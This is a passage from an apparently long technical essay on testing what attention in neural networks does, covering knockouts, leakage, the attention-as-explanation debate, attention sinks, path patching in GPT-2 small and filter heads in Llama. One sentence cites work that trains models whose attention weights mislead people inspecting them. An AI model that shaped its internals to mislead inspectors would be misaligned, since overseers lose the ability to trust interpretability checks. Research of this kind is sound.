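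Another experiment used simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of four networks, blocking attention to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy from 99% to about 50%, the level of guessing. The fourth network, trained in the same way from a different random start, took some of the information from the subject in the first layer. Blocking attention to the subject in both layers made it fail too.

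### A control in the same prompt

A better control blocks a connection of the same kind in the same heads. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) uses questions with such a control built in. In one, a festival needs a speaker on Feng Shui and has two equally experienced candidates, a Chinese person and a Caucasian American. The model can choose either person or answer that both would be suitable. Floro and Benedetto treat the benchmark's preferred answers as labels and take no position on who should be chosen.

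They measured the preference for the neutral answer as

S = log [ P(either) / (P(first person) + P(second person)) ]

and compared prompts in which one identity is related to the item with prompts in which neither is:

ΔS = S(one related) − S(none related)

ΔS was negative on average in all eight models, so the presence of a related identity made the models more likely to choose a person. The comparison cancels out any general bias toward one of the answer letters.

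The eight models form four pairs, each with a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, and an instruct model, which was trained further to follow instructions. In each instruct model, a classifier picked the two or three heads whose attention from the identities to the item best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. This evidence was only correlational, so Floro and Benedetto blocked attention from the related identity to the item in those heads, and then in the same heads of the matching base model. As a control, they blocked attention from the *unrelated* identity to the same item. The table shows the percentage change in the size of ΔS.

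| Model | Related identity, instruct | Unrelated identity, instruct | Related identity, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | −13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | −14.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −17.4% |

The control slightly increased ΔS, perhaps because the unrelated identity competes with the related one. If disturbing these heads simply damaged the models, the control should have reduced ΔS as well. To test the choice of heads, Floro and Benedetto ran a second control in which they blocked the related identity in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers of each instruct model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

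They also varied the strength of the disturbance:

output = blocked output + α · (normal output − blocked output)

Setting α = 0 gives the knockout, α = 1 leaves the head working normally, and values above 1 strengthen the connection beyond normal. In four of the eight models, ΔS grew steadily with α and ended 5–11% above normal. In both versions of Llama, it dropped sharply at α = 3. A graded response makes it less likely that the knockout's effect was an artifact of removing the connection completely. It doesn't separate the effect of the missing payload from that of the rescaling, because α scales both together.

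### Blocking a route to repair errors

Few kinds of damage to a model will correct its mistakes, though many can lower its accuracy. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to study vision-language models, which turn images into tokens and process them alongside text. The models answered questions about one image while seeing up to five irrelevant ones. Five irrelevant images lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 13.1 points. Telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of those points, so failing to identify the right image can't have been the main problem.

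The experimenters collected 2,323 questions that the model got wrong only when the distracting images were present, and 4,118 that it got right either way. They then blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of 28.

| Connections blocked | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From distracting images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| From distracting images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
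| From distracting images to the final token only | 3% | 2% |
| From all preceding tokens to image tokens | 10% | 57% |

Luck can't easily explain why 47% of questions were repaired and 5% lost. Some repairs could be luck, since a borderline question may flip after any disturbance, but the minor disturbance in the third row flipped few questions in either direction. The last row reproduces an existing remedy that tries to keep images from influencing one another. In these layers it did far more harm than good, and it still let the distracting images influence the question.

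Blocking the connections to text in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the errors, only ten points more than blocking them in just the nine middle layers. On individual benchmarks, blocking them in the first nine layers repaired 8–33% of the errors, and blocking them in the last ten repaired 5–13%. Huynh and colleagues had also found that the final token's attention to the question peaked at layer 14, one of the nine middle layers. The question's tokens probably pick up irrelevant content from the images first, and the final token then picks it up from the question.

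### Leakage through intermediate tokens

This sequence explains why blocking the final token's attention to the images repaired so little. The information reached the final token through other tokens, and the knockout did not block those connections.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) describe the same leak in a test of where to put a question in a prompt. They blocked the final token from attending to the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. When the question came after the image, accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. Only the final token was blocked, so the punctuation and answer instructions after the question could still take in its content, and the final token could attend to them.

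Rescaling can make the leak worse. Suppose the final token gives a weight of 0.6 to the question and 0.4 to a comma, and half of what the comma carries came from the question. The question then supplies 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the head's output. After the knockout, rescaling raises the comma's weight to 1, so the question supplies 0.5. Zeroing the question's weight after the softmax, without rescaling, would leave 0.2.

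Leakage may also explain a gap between two results in the robot experiments. Averaged over four sets of tasks, preventing π0.5's movement tokens from attending to any text lowered performance by about 14 points, but blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. The only other text tokens are a beginning-of-text marker and a newline, which may have picked up information from the instruction earlier. Alternatively, blocking these two tokens may have disrupted the attention weights, as it would if one of them were an attention sink.

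An experimenter can block the intermediate tokens too, but the test reveals less about any particular route. Once no token can attend to the question, the knockout amounts to deleting it. A wider knockout can also create false information. When Shi and colleagues prevented text and image tokens from attending to each other while π0.5 processed the prompt, success on the long tasks fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also blocked the movement tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The text tokens, cut off from the images, had apparently been passing false information to the later steps. This happened on only one of the four sets of tasks.

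### What null and partial results mean

With the question before the image, the same knockout on Qwen3-VL changed accuracy by +0.004, practically nothing. Abhinandan and colleagues can rule out a faulty test, because it had an effect when the question came last. They also blocked the image and a random span of the same size:

| Final token can't attend to | Question before image | Question after image |
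|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random span | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The null result shows only that the final token's direct attention to the question made no measurable difference on these prompts. The final token may still have received information about the question through the image tokens. It depended on those tokens, and Abhinandan and colleagues found that a question placed before them changed their activations.

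A connection can also have little effect because a stronger one outweighs it. Khan and colleagues trained another version of their model on shuffled names, so that it learned to rely on descriptions. It followed a misplaced name on only 11.2% of questions, and blocking the names lowered this to 4.7%. Blocking the descriptions instead raised the figure to 56–58% in their name-randomised models, so the models still used the names when descriptions were unavailable. Compensation by later layers (self-repair) can hide a connection in a similar way. It is therefore worth blocking a connection's likely substitutes as well before dismissing the connection.

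A partial loss, backed by good controls, shows that the model uses the connection, but not how much of the information travels that way. A 23.5% fall in ΔS doesn't mean that 23.5% of cultural binding passes through three heads, because leakage can hide part of the effect and rescaling can add to it. How large a drop is also depends on the scale of the measure. If guessing gives 0.5, the drop from 0.588 to 0.532 removed about 64% of the model's advantage over guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.020 to 0.096, is compatible with losing anything from about a quarter of that advantage to all of it.

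Shi and colleagues describe the connections whose loss made their robots fail as "necessary under this defined intervention". Limiting the claim this way is sensible even when the robots fail completely, because a knockout removes both a token's attention weight and the information the token contributes. Blocking a head that attended to the same position on every input would cause the same failure, even though that head selects nothing. In the bracket network, one could instead move the 98% of the weight from the matching bracket to a different open bracket. If the weight determines which bracket the network uses, the network should then close that one.

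## Where attention points and what it carries

An attention head multiplies each token's value by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight can contribute a lot of information or almost none. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and their values are 0.01, 10 and 5. The output is 0.009 + 0.6 + 0.2, or about 0.81. The first token gets 90% of the attention but supplies only about 1% of the output. If its value were 10, it would supply 92%.

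In a real head the values are vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured a token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector:

contribution of token j = aⱼ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value after the head converts it for the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ means vector length. Earlier studies concluded from the weights alone that BERT, a language model from 2018, attends heavily to special tokens such as separators. By the new measure, those tokens contribute little. Frequent words often have the same combination of high weights and short vectors, according to the summary of this work in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025).

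A vector's length is still only an observed quantity. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, so testing whether a contribution matters still requires intervening on it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first tried this while debating whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly tested LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and update a running state. Their LSTMs read in both directions, so the state at each word could hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of the states, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

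Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. They kept the states fixed and shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternatives emphasised "was", and both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

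The search is weaker evidence than the shuffle. With two classes, the final layer's score is a weighted sum of one number per word:

score = Σₜ aₜ · sₜ

where sₜ is the score that the state at word t would get by itself. Suppose three words have scores of 3, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The two sets of weights have nothing in common, yet the weights clearly matter, because reordering the first set can give 2.5 or 1.5. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights and only two conditions to meet (the weights must sum to 1 and the score must stay the same). A search will nearly always find something. A shuffle isn't looking for a harmless alternative, so when it does no harm, the words' states were probably interchangeable.

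There were exceptions. When the model detected diabetes from a patient's hospital notes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words are enough to identify the condition.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In the models that attended to whole sentences, they compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. Neither removal changed the predicted class in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

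They then removed items one at a time until the prediction changed. Starting with the highest attention weights often took fewer removals than going in random order. In many cases, ranking the items by gradient (how much a small change in each weight would affect the decision) took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

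A recurrent network can spread the evidence over many positions, so it matters little which of them the attention layer weights most. This partly explains why predictions often survive the removal of many attention weights. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent layers with ones that mix each word only with its near neighbours, the prediction changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing at all, the number fell further, and ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

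### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. The alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a model. They argued that a fair comparison requires a trained model that produces different weights across the whole dataset. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection and trains models whose real weights could mislead someone inspecting them.

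Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such rivals by rewarding a model for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original's. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. On film reviews, one rival reached a distance of 0.615 and an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. (F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) So a properly trained model can predict as well as the original with very different attention weights, which is close to what Jain and Wallace had claimed. On some other tasks, moving the weights that far reduced accuracy.

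The rival weights did worse in a second test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that sees each word separately, and imposed weights on it from outside. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
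| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights pick out informative words, and the rival's weights are much worse at this except on the anaemia task. But this comparison is closer to decoding than to a causal test, and network B's idle g would pass that kind of test too. The film-review rival predicted as well as the original even though its weights emphasised unhelpful words, presumably because its states carried the evidence to the positions of those words.

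I would therefore treat these as two separate questions. Whether a heat map of attention weights reasonably explains a decision depends on what one wants from an explanation, as Wiegreffe and Pinter say. Whether a particular trained model depends on its attention weights is a narrower question, which can be tested with replacement weights even if the model could not produce them itself.

 Unfamiliar weights might do harm merely by being unfamiliar, but that can't explain why they so often did none.

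Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news-sorting tasks, these did almost as well as models with attention (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942), so results on these tasks are weak evidence either way about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Later work also found limits to the trained-rival test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large distance between two sets of weights doesn't show whether the rival's weights are misleading or a second good explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train rivals for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but got no clearly different weights.

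### What carries over to transformers

These classifiers had one or two attention layers, and the experimenters changed only the last one, just before the prediction. Serrano and Smith warn that they didn't test models with several heads, or ones in which every token attends to the others. We can therefore infer little about transformers from the proportion of changes that were harmless. The result can be very different in other networks, such as the bracket networks, which failed when they lost one connection.

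The reason for the indifference does apply to transformers, because information also passes between their tokens. A weight on the position of "waste" therefore isn't simply a weight on that word. How well attention picks out important words also varies in transformers. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations by a win rate, where anything below 50% counts as misleading. For GPT-2, attention scored 70.8% on news articles and 44.0% on film reviews.

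The calibration rule from the animal experiments also applies here. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT. It verifies that its disturbance shifted 16–24% of the attention before testing whether behaviour changed as predicted.

### Two uses for an attention sink

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from nearly every token, so sinks are useful for testing what a high attention weight means. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied sinks in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects a summary of the image. In several models, the class token was the main sink in the early layers, and ordinary patches were the main sinks in deeper layers.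 Some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

Fesser and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the head is doing nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add still has to attend to something, and attending to a token with a near-zero value keeps the head's output near zero. They call this an *adaptive NOP*, after the "no operation" instruction in computer processors. It is adaptive because the same head can do useful work for other tokens.

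A head with a sink s has the output

output = aₛ·vₛ + (1 − aₛ) · (weighted average of the other values)

If vₛ is zero, only the second term remains, and 1 − aₛ acts like the gate g. Attention to token s can therefore limit what the other tokens add to the residual stream.

A head could also produce nothing if its values cancelled, but not easily when one token has most of the weight. If the sink's weight is at least 1 − ε, the output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than V, then

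‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives an attention weight of 0.9, the output is exactly zero, and the other value vectors are at most 10 long, then the sink's value vector can be at most 1.11 long. This limit approaches zero as the sink's weight approaches 1.

In the second explanation, *broadcast*, the sink has a value of ordinary size and sends it to every token. All the updates are then multiples of one vector. Fesser and colleagues detect this with the *stable rank*, the total squared size of the updates divided by their total squared size along the direction where that total is largest. If two tokens both receive the update (3, 0), the stable rank is 18/18 = 1. If one receives (3, 0) and the other receives (0, 3), it is 18/9 = 2.

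Both signatures appeared in DINOv2-G, a large pretrained vision model, in two groups of sinks that attention maps alone would not have separated. One group, mostly in the early and middle layers, had values less than 0.2 times the usual length. Another, in deeper layers, had values of normal length and a stable rank of about 1.

### Disturbing the value and the attention separately

To test the explanations, Fesser and colleagues trained small networks on two artificial tasks. In one, the do-nothing task, an attention head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel others to zero. It could use as a sink a spare token that was the same on every input. Tokens that needed no change put 99.3% of their attention on the spare token, and the others put 1.2% on it. The spare token's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's.

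In the broadcast task, a two-layer network had to find one source token in each input and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers attended to the right source, with average weights of 93% and 97%.

The experimenters then disturbed each sink in four ways. Three interventions changed the sink's value and kept the attention weights fixed. The fourth removed attention to the sink, rescaled the remaining weights and kept the values fixed. The table gives the mean squared error on each task.

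| Disturbance | Do-nothing sink | Broadcast sink, layer 1 | Broadcast sink, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

Setting the do-nothing sink's value to zero made no difference because it was already nearly zero. Replacing it with an ordinary value did serious damage, almost all of it to the tokens that relied on the sink. The large attention weight on the sink could therefore transmit a large update, but normally didn't because the value was so small. The third row is uninformative for this sink because the spare token, and therefore its value, is the same on every input.

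Removing attention to the do-nothing sink raised the error more than sevenfold, although the sink supplied almost nothing. This is an extreme case of the rescaling problem with attention knockouts, because the other weights grow about 140-fold.

Zeroing a broadcast sink's value was very harmful, while zeroing an ordinary token's value raised the error only to 0.055 in layer 1 and 0.049 in layer 2. But we can't tell from the damage what a value carries. The donor replacement in the third row is more useful for that, because if the value carries the source's content, every position should receive the donor's source instead of the original one.

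In layer 2, the output changed in the predicted direction, with a *cosine similarity* of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The error, measured against the answer that the donor's source would require, fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Substituting an ordinary value from the donor changed the output by about as much but raised this error to 2.123, so only the first replacement transferred the content.

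In layer 1, the cosine similarity was only 0.16. Zeroing the value there did even more damage than in layer 2, but replacing it with another input's value worked nearly as well as keeping the original. The layer's attention map does not show this difference. Layer 1 may need something that all its sink values share.

Fesser and colleagues also gave the network a separate route for shared information, which pools all the tokens into one vector and returns it to each of them. During training, they penalized shared updates from attention. The largest share of attention on any one token in layer 2 fell from 0.91 to 0.06, and the network still did the task. Replacing the pooled vector with a donor's moved the output in the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, so the network was still broadcasting shared information after the sink disappeared from the attention map.

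### The same broadcast for every image

In pretrained vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues applied the same disturbances and measured how much the patches' final vectors changed. Do-nothing sinks behaved as they had in the small network. Zeroing their values or swapping them between images had little effect, while inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention changed the vectors much more.

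Broadcast sinks were sensitive to zeroing and to losing the attention, so they add something that later layers respond to. Surprisingly, replacing a sink's value with its value from a different image, or with the head's average sink value, changed the final vectors much less than replacing it with an ordinary value, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image.

That resembles layer 1 of the small network more than layer 2. It also resembles network C, whose g added a fixed amount whichever signal the network was supposed to report. A sink of this kind affects later activations, but its value carries little information about the current image. The head may still vary which tokens receive the fixed vector and how much of it they receive. These tests also measure effects only up to the patches' final vectors, so they don't show how much the models' performance on any visual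 task depends on the sinks.

### Changing the weights, then the values

The sinks show why a test of attention needs two disturbances. For one receiving token, the changes in a head's output are

from new weights: Σⱼ Δaⱼ · vⱼ

from new values: Σⱼ aⱼ · Δvⱼ

where Δ means the change in a quantity. The changes in the weights sum to zero, so the first expression is zero whenever all the values are equal. It measures whether the tokens offer different things, which Jain and Wallace's LSTMs often seemed not to. The second is small if the altered token has little weight, and it depends on what the new value is.

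The replacement value should come from a different input, because swapping two tokens' values within the same input has the same effect as swapping their weights and so adds no new information. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 3.7, and either swap changes it to 1.3. The experimenter must also replace only the value and leave the token's residual stream unchanged. The head computes keys from the same stream, so a change there would alter the weights too.

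Take the earlier prompt that asks what the red box holds, with a key in the red box and a coin in the blue one, and suppose a head at the last token gives most of its weight to "key". Three runs would separate the weight from the payload:

1. Move the weight from "key" to "coin" and keep the values. The answer should become "coin".
2. Restore the weights, and replace the value at "key" with the value at "ring" from another prompt. The answer should become "ring".
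3. Keep the value from "ring" and move the weight to "coin" again. The answer should be "coin".

The third run matters because the first two could each succeed for a different reason. If the weight selects the source, the inserted value should affect the answer only while the weight is on it. If the model still answers "ring", the inserted value is reaching the output by another route, perhaps through other tokens that attend to the same position.

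## Testing whether one attention head steers another

In the prompt about the red and blue boxes, moving a head's weight from "key" to "coin" tests whether the weight selects the answer, but it doesn't explain why the weight was on "key". The weights depend on the query and keys, which the head computes from the residual stream. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's query, and so where the later head attends, by adding to the stream.

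Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later head's query is (2, 0). Without the division by √d, the scores are 2 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If an earlier head adds (−2, 2) to the query, the query becomes (0, 2) and the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, although neither token has changed. In this case, the earlier head is the controller, and the later head's attention is part of the downstream processing.

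Changing the keys would also change the attention weights. But if the instruction about what to select comes after the items, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the items' keys, so it can redirect attention among them only through the queries of later tokens.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Replacing a head's output affects everything after it, so a changed answer doesn't show which route the effect took. Suppose head A outputs a, a later head B outputs b = 3a, and the network's output is a + b. On the original prompt a is 2, so b is 6 and the output is 8. On another prompt a is 0. We can bring that 0 into the original run in three ways:

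| What receives a = 0 | b | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after A (*total effect*) | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Only the final sum (*direct effect*) | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Only head B (*indirect effect*) | 0 | 2 | −6 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because this network only adds. If the output were a·b, either change alone would take it from 12 to 0, and so would both together. Effects can also cancel. If b = −a and the output is a + b, the total effect of A is zero because its direct effect and its effect through B are equal and opposite.

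To find out whether one head steers another, we need the effect that passes through the later head's query. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced *path patching* for this purpose. It changes one component's output only as it reaches a chosen later input:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its output from the second prompt, and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
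3. During this run, record the query that the receiving head would compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.
5. Compare the result with the undisturbed run.

Step 2 holds the outputs of the other attention heads fixed, which excludes only the routes from sender to receiver that pass through those heads. A route may still pass through feed-forward layers, which the method recomputes and which work on one token position at a time.

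### How GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name

Wang and colleagues used the method to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns a higher probability to the correct name, here Mary, than to the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For the second prompt, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They patched each head's direct route to the logits and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 where patching most weakened the model's preference for the right answer. At the last token, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, and they copy whichever name they attend to, so the team called them *name-mover heads*.

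Wang and colleagues then patched the route from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Doing this for any of four heads in layers 7 and 8 significantly lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these four *S-inhibition heads* because the heads normally reduce attention to the sentence's subject, S. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John".

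This experiment disrupts the signal by replacing it with one from a sentence with no repeated name. The replacement carries no information about which name to avoid, so the only predicted effect is a weaker preference for Mary.

Wang and colleagues also transplanted the signal from donor sentences in which a name *was* repeated. They distinguished a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, from a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared. For example, the donor "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" repeats the same name as the original but puts it first in the pair. If the position signal steers the name movers, they should avoid the first name in the original sentence, Mary, and the model should answer "John".

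The table gives the logit difference after the transplant. Negative values mean that the model prefers the wrong name.

| Name repeated in the donor | First occurrence in the same place | First occurrence in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| Same name as in the original | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The original's other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

All three donors with a changed position reversed the model's average preference. A simple sum reproduces the six values with an average error of about 0.3:

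logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, an unrelated or the other name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

The −1.96 result is the most informative because that donor contained neither Mary nor John. The S-inhibition heads therefore can't have carried the word "John", only information about which position to avoid. The earlier proposal to replay one prompt's record on a prompt with a ring and a pen uses the same safeguard.

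When both signals were reversed, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it, as the hypothesis predicts. But these transplants replaced the four heads' whole outputs, not just the part that reaches the name movers' queries, so some of the effect may have reached them through other paths.

### What later work changed

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, narrowed the signal down much further. They split each head's output matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components accounted for most of the influence on a name mover in layer 9. They measured how much more the name mover attended to the right name than to the repeated one. Deleting one component in one head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%.

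They then replaced a head's output with a multiple of one such direction. Increasing the multiple moved the name mover's attention away from one of the two positions, and decreasing it moved attention away from the other, regardless of which name was in which position. The experimenters chose the inserted vector, so it carried no information from the current sentence. This confirms that position can steer the name mover without any information about the names.

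The same signal also affects a task with more items. The prompt lists several objects, then lists all but one of them again, and the model must name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues set three components from S-inhibition heads to values in a region associated with the missing object's position. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%, although the experimenters had to supply the correct position.

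In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the task has a single circuit. Their method starts from one attention weight and searches for the smallest set of earlier signals whose removal would push that weight below a threshold. It calculates this set from one run of the model, without patching, so they could trace each prompt separately.

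In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. One name mover received markedly different signals in the two groups. When the repeated name came first, several heads marked the correct name as the second item in a pair, while when the repeated name came second, the signals reflected more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits fell into groups by sentence wording rather than name order.

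An average over both orders can thus show that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers without showing that they do so in the same way each time. The two accounts may also overlap, since the component that Merullo and colleagues studied takes opposite signs for the two positions, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups.

### Instructions that choose between text and image

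In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in models that read both text and images. They gave the models an image and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction to follow either the image or the passage.

Zhang and colleagues first blocked attention in windows of three layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking the route from the image or passage to the instruction's tokens did much more harm than blocking the route to the answer, which made little difference. Only the tokens that specified which source to use mattered. Blocking the route to nearby tokens about the answer's format had little effect, so being close to the answer doesn't explain the result. They call the instruction tokens *anchors* because the competing information collects there before it reaches the answer.

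They also tracked which answer the instruction tokens' intermediate vectors favoured at each layer, by applying the model's final output matrix to those vectors. In early layers, the vectors favoured the answer from the specified source in about half of cases, no better than chance. In later layers, they did so in over 95% of cases. A small number of heads in the later layers seemed to be responsible for most of this increase.

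One experiment set the outputs of these heads to zero at the instruction tokens to disrupt the signal. With 40 heads zeroed, about 5% of the total, the model followed the text about 60 percentage points less often on examples it had originally got right. Zeroing random heads had minimal effect. With 30 of the chosen heads zeroed, scores on general tests barely changed (from 63.1 to 63.3 on questions about text in images, and from 68.3 to 66.9 on a test of general knowledge). Amplifying 30 heads corrected up to about 60% of the examples the model had originally got wrong.

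The errors corrected by amplifying the heads are better evidence than the losses from disrupting them, but they don't show that the heads *select* a source. Zhang and colleagues picked heads by how far their outputs pushed the instruction tokens towards the right answer. A head that merely carried the right answer would pass that test, and amplifying it would also correct errors. The researchers recorded, disrupted and amplified the signal, but don't report transplanting it between prompts. One could take these heads' outputs from a prompt that says to follow the image and insert them into a second prompt, with a different image and passage, that says to follow the text. If the heads carry the choice of source, the model should switch to the answer from the second prompt's image.

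### Moving a selection criterion to another list

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did this kind of transplant in Llama-70B, which has 80 layers. A typical prompt contains a list (a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen) and a request for the fruit. At the last token, certain heads in the middle layers attend to the peach.

Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded these heads' queries and inserted them into a prompt with a different question, such as which item is a vehicle, and a list that shared no items with the first. If the query carries the criterion "is a fruit", the heads should now attend to the fruit in the new list, and the model should name it even though the question is about vehicles.

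They searched for a small set of heads whose queries would together produce this switch and found 79 *filter heads*, fewer than 2% of the total. They then tested the set on 512 examples. The table shows how often the model ranked the predicted item above the others in the list.

| Intervention | Predicted item ranked first |
|---|---|
| Move the query to a new list | 86.3% |
| Move a query from a list that had no matching item | 80% |
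| Add the queries for two categories, to select either | 65% |
| Move the query and swap the keys of two items | 78.3% |
| Move the queries of 79 random heads | 0% |

The second row shows that the query did not carry the original answer, since the original list had none. In the fourth row, the experimenters moved the fruit query and then exchanged the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The heads attended to the unrelated item, and the model usually chose it. The query therefore carries the criterion, the key determines which item matches it, and the value still supplies the item at the selected position.

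Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model normally needs the filter heads by forcing them, at the last token, to attend only to the beginning-of-text marker. Accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when random heads were restricted instead. The transplant can't show whether the heads are needed, because patching in a signal tests only whether that signal is sufficient.

The heads implement only some kinds of selection. Heads identified using objects also worked for people's professions (83.6%), but less well for nationalities (50.4%) and hardly at all for rhyming words (4.1%). Counting the matching items used a separate set of 64 heads, and disabling those lowered accuracy only to 89.8%.

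Whether the question comes before or after the list matters even more. Llama-70B was right 99.3% of the time in either order, but transplanting queries between prompts almost never worked when the question came first. In that order, the model can mark each item as a match or not while reading the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each item's internal vectors with vectors from neutral text that contained the same word. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first and only to 96% when it came last. They also planted the mark for a match on an item that matched neither question, and the model tended to choose that item when the question came first.

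When a prompt begins with the question, the main controlling signal is in the items, so a researcher who tested only such prompts might conclude that these heads don't carry the criterion.

### Attributing an attention score to features

The filter-head experiments moved the whole query from one prompt to another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to identify what inside a query or key produces an attention score. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often describe what each one responds to.

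If the stream at the receiving token is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the stream at the source token is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the attention score becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · wᵢⱼ + remainder

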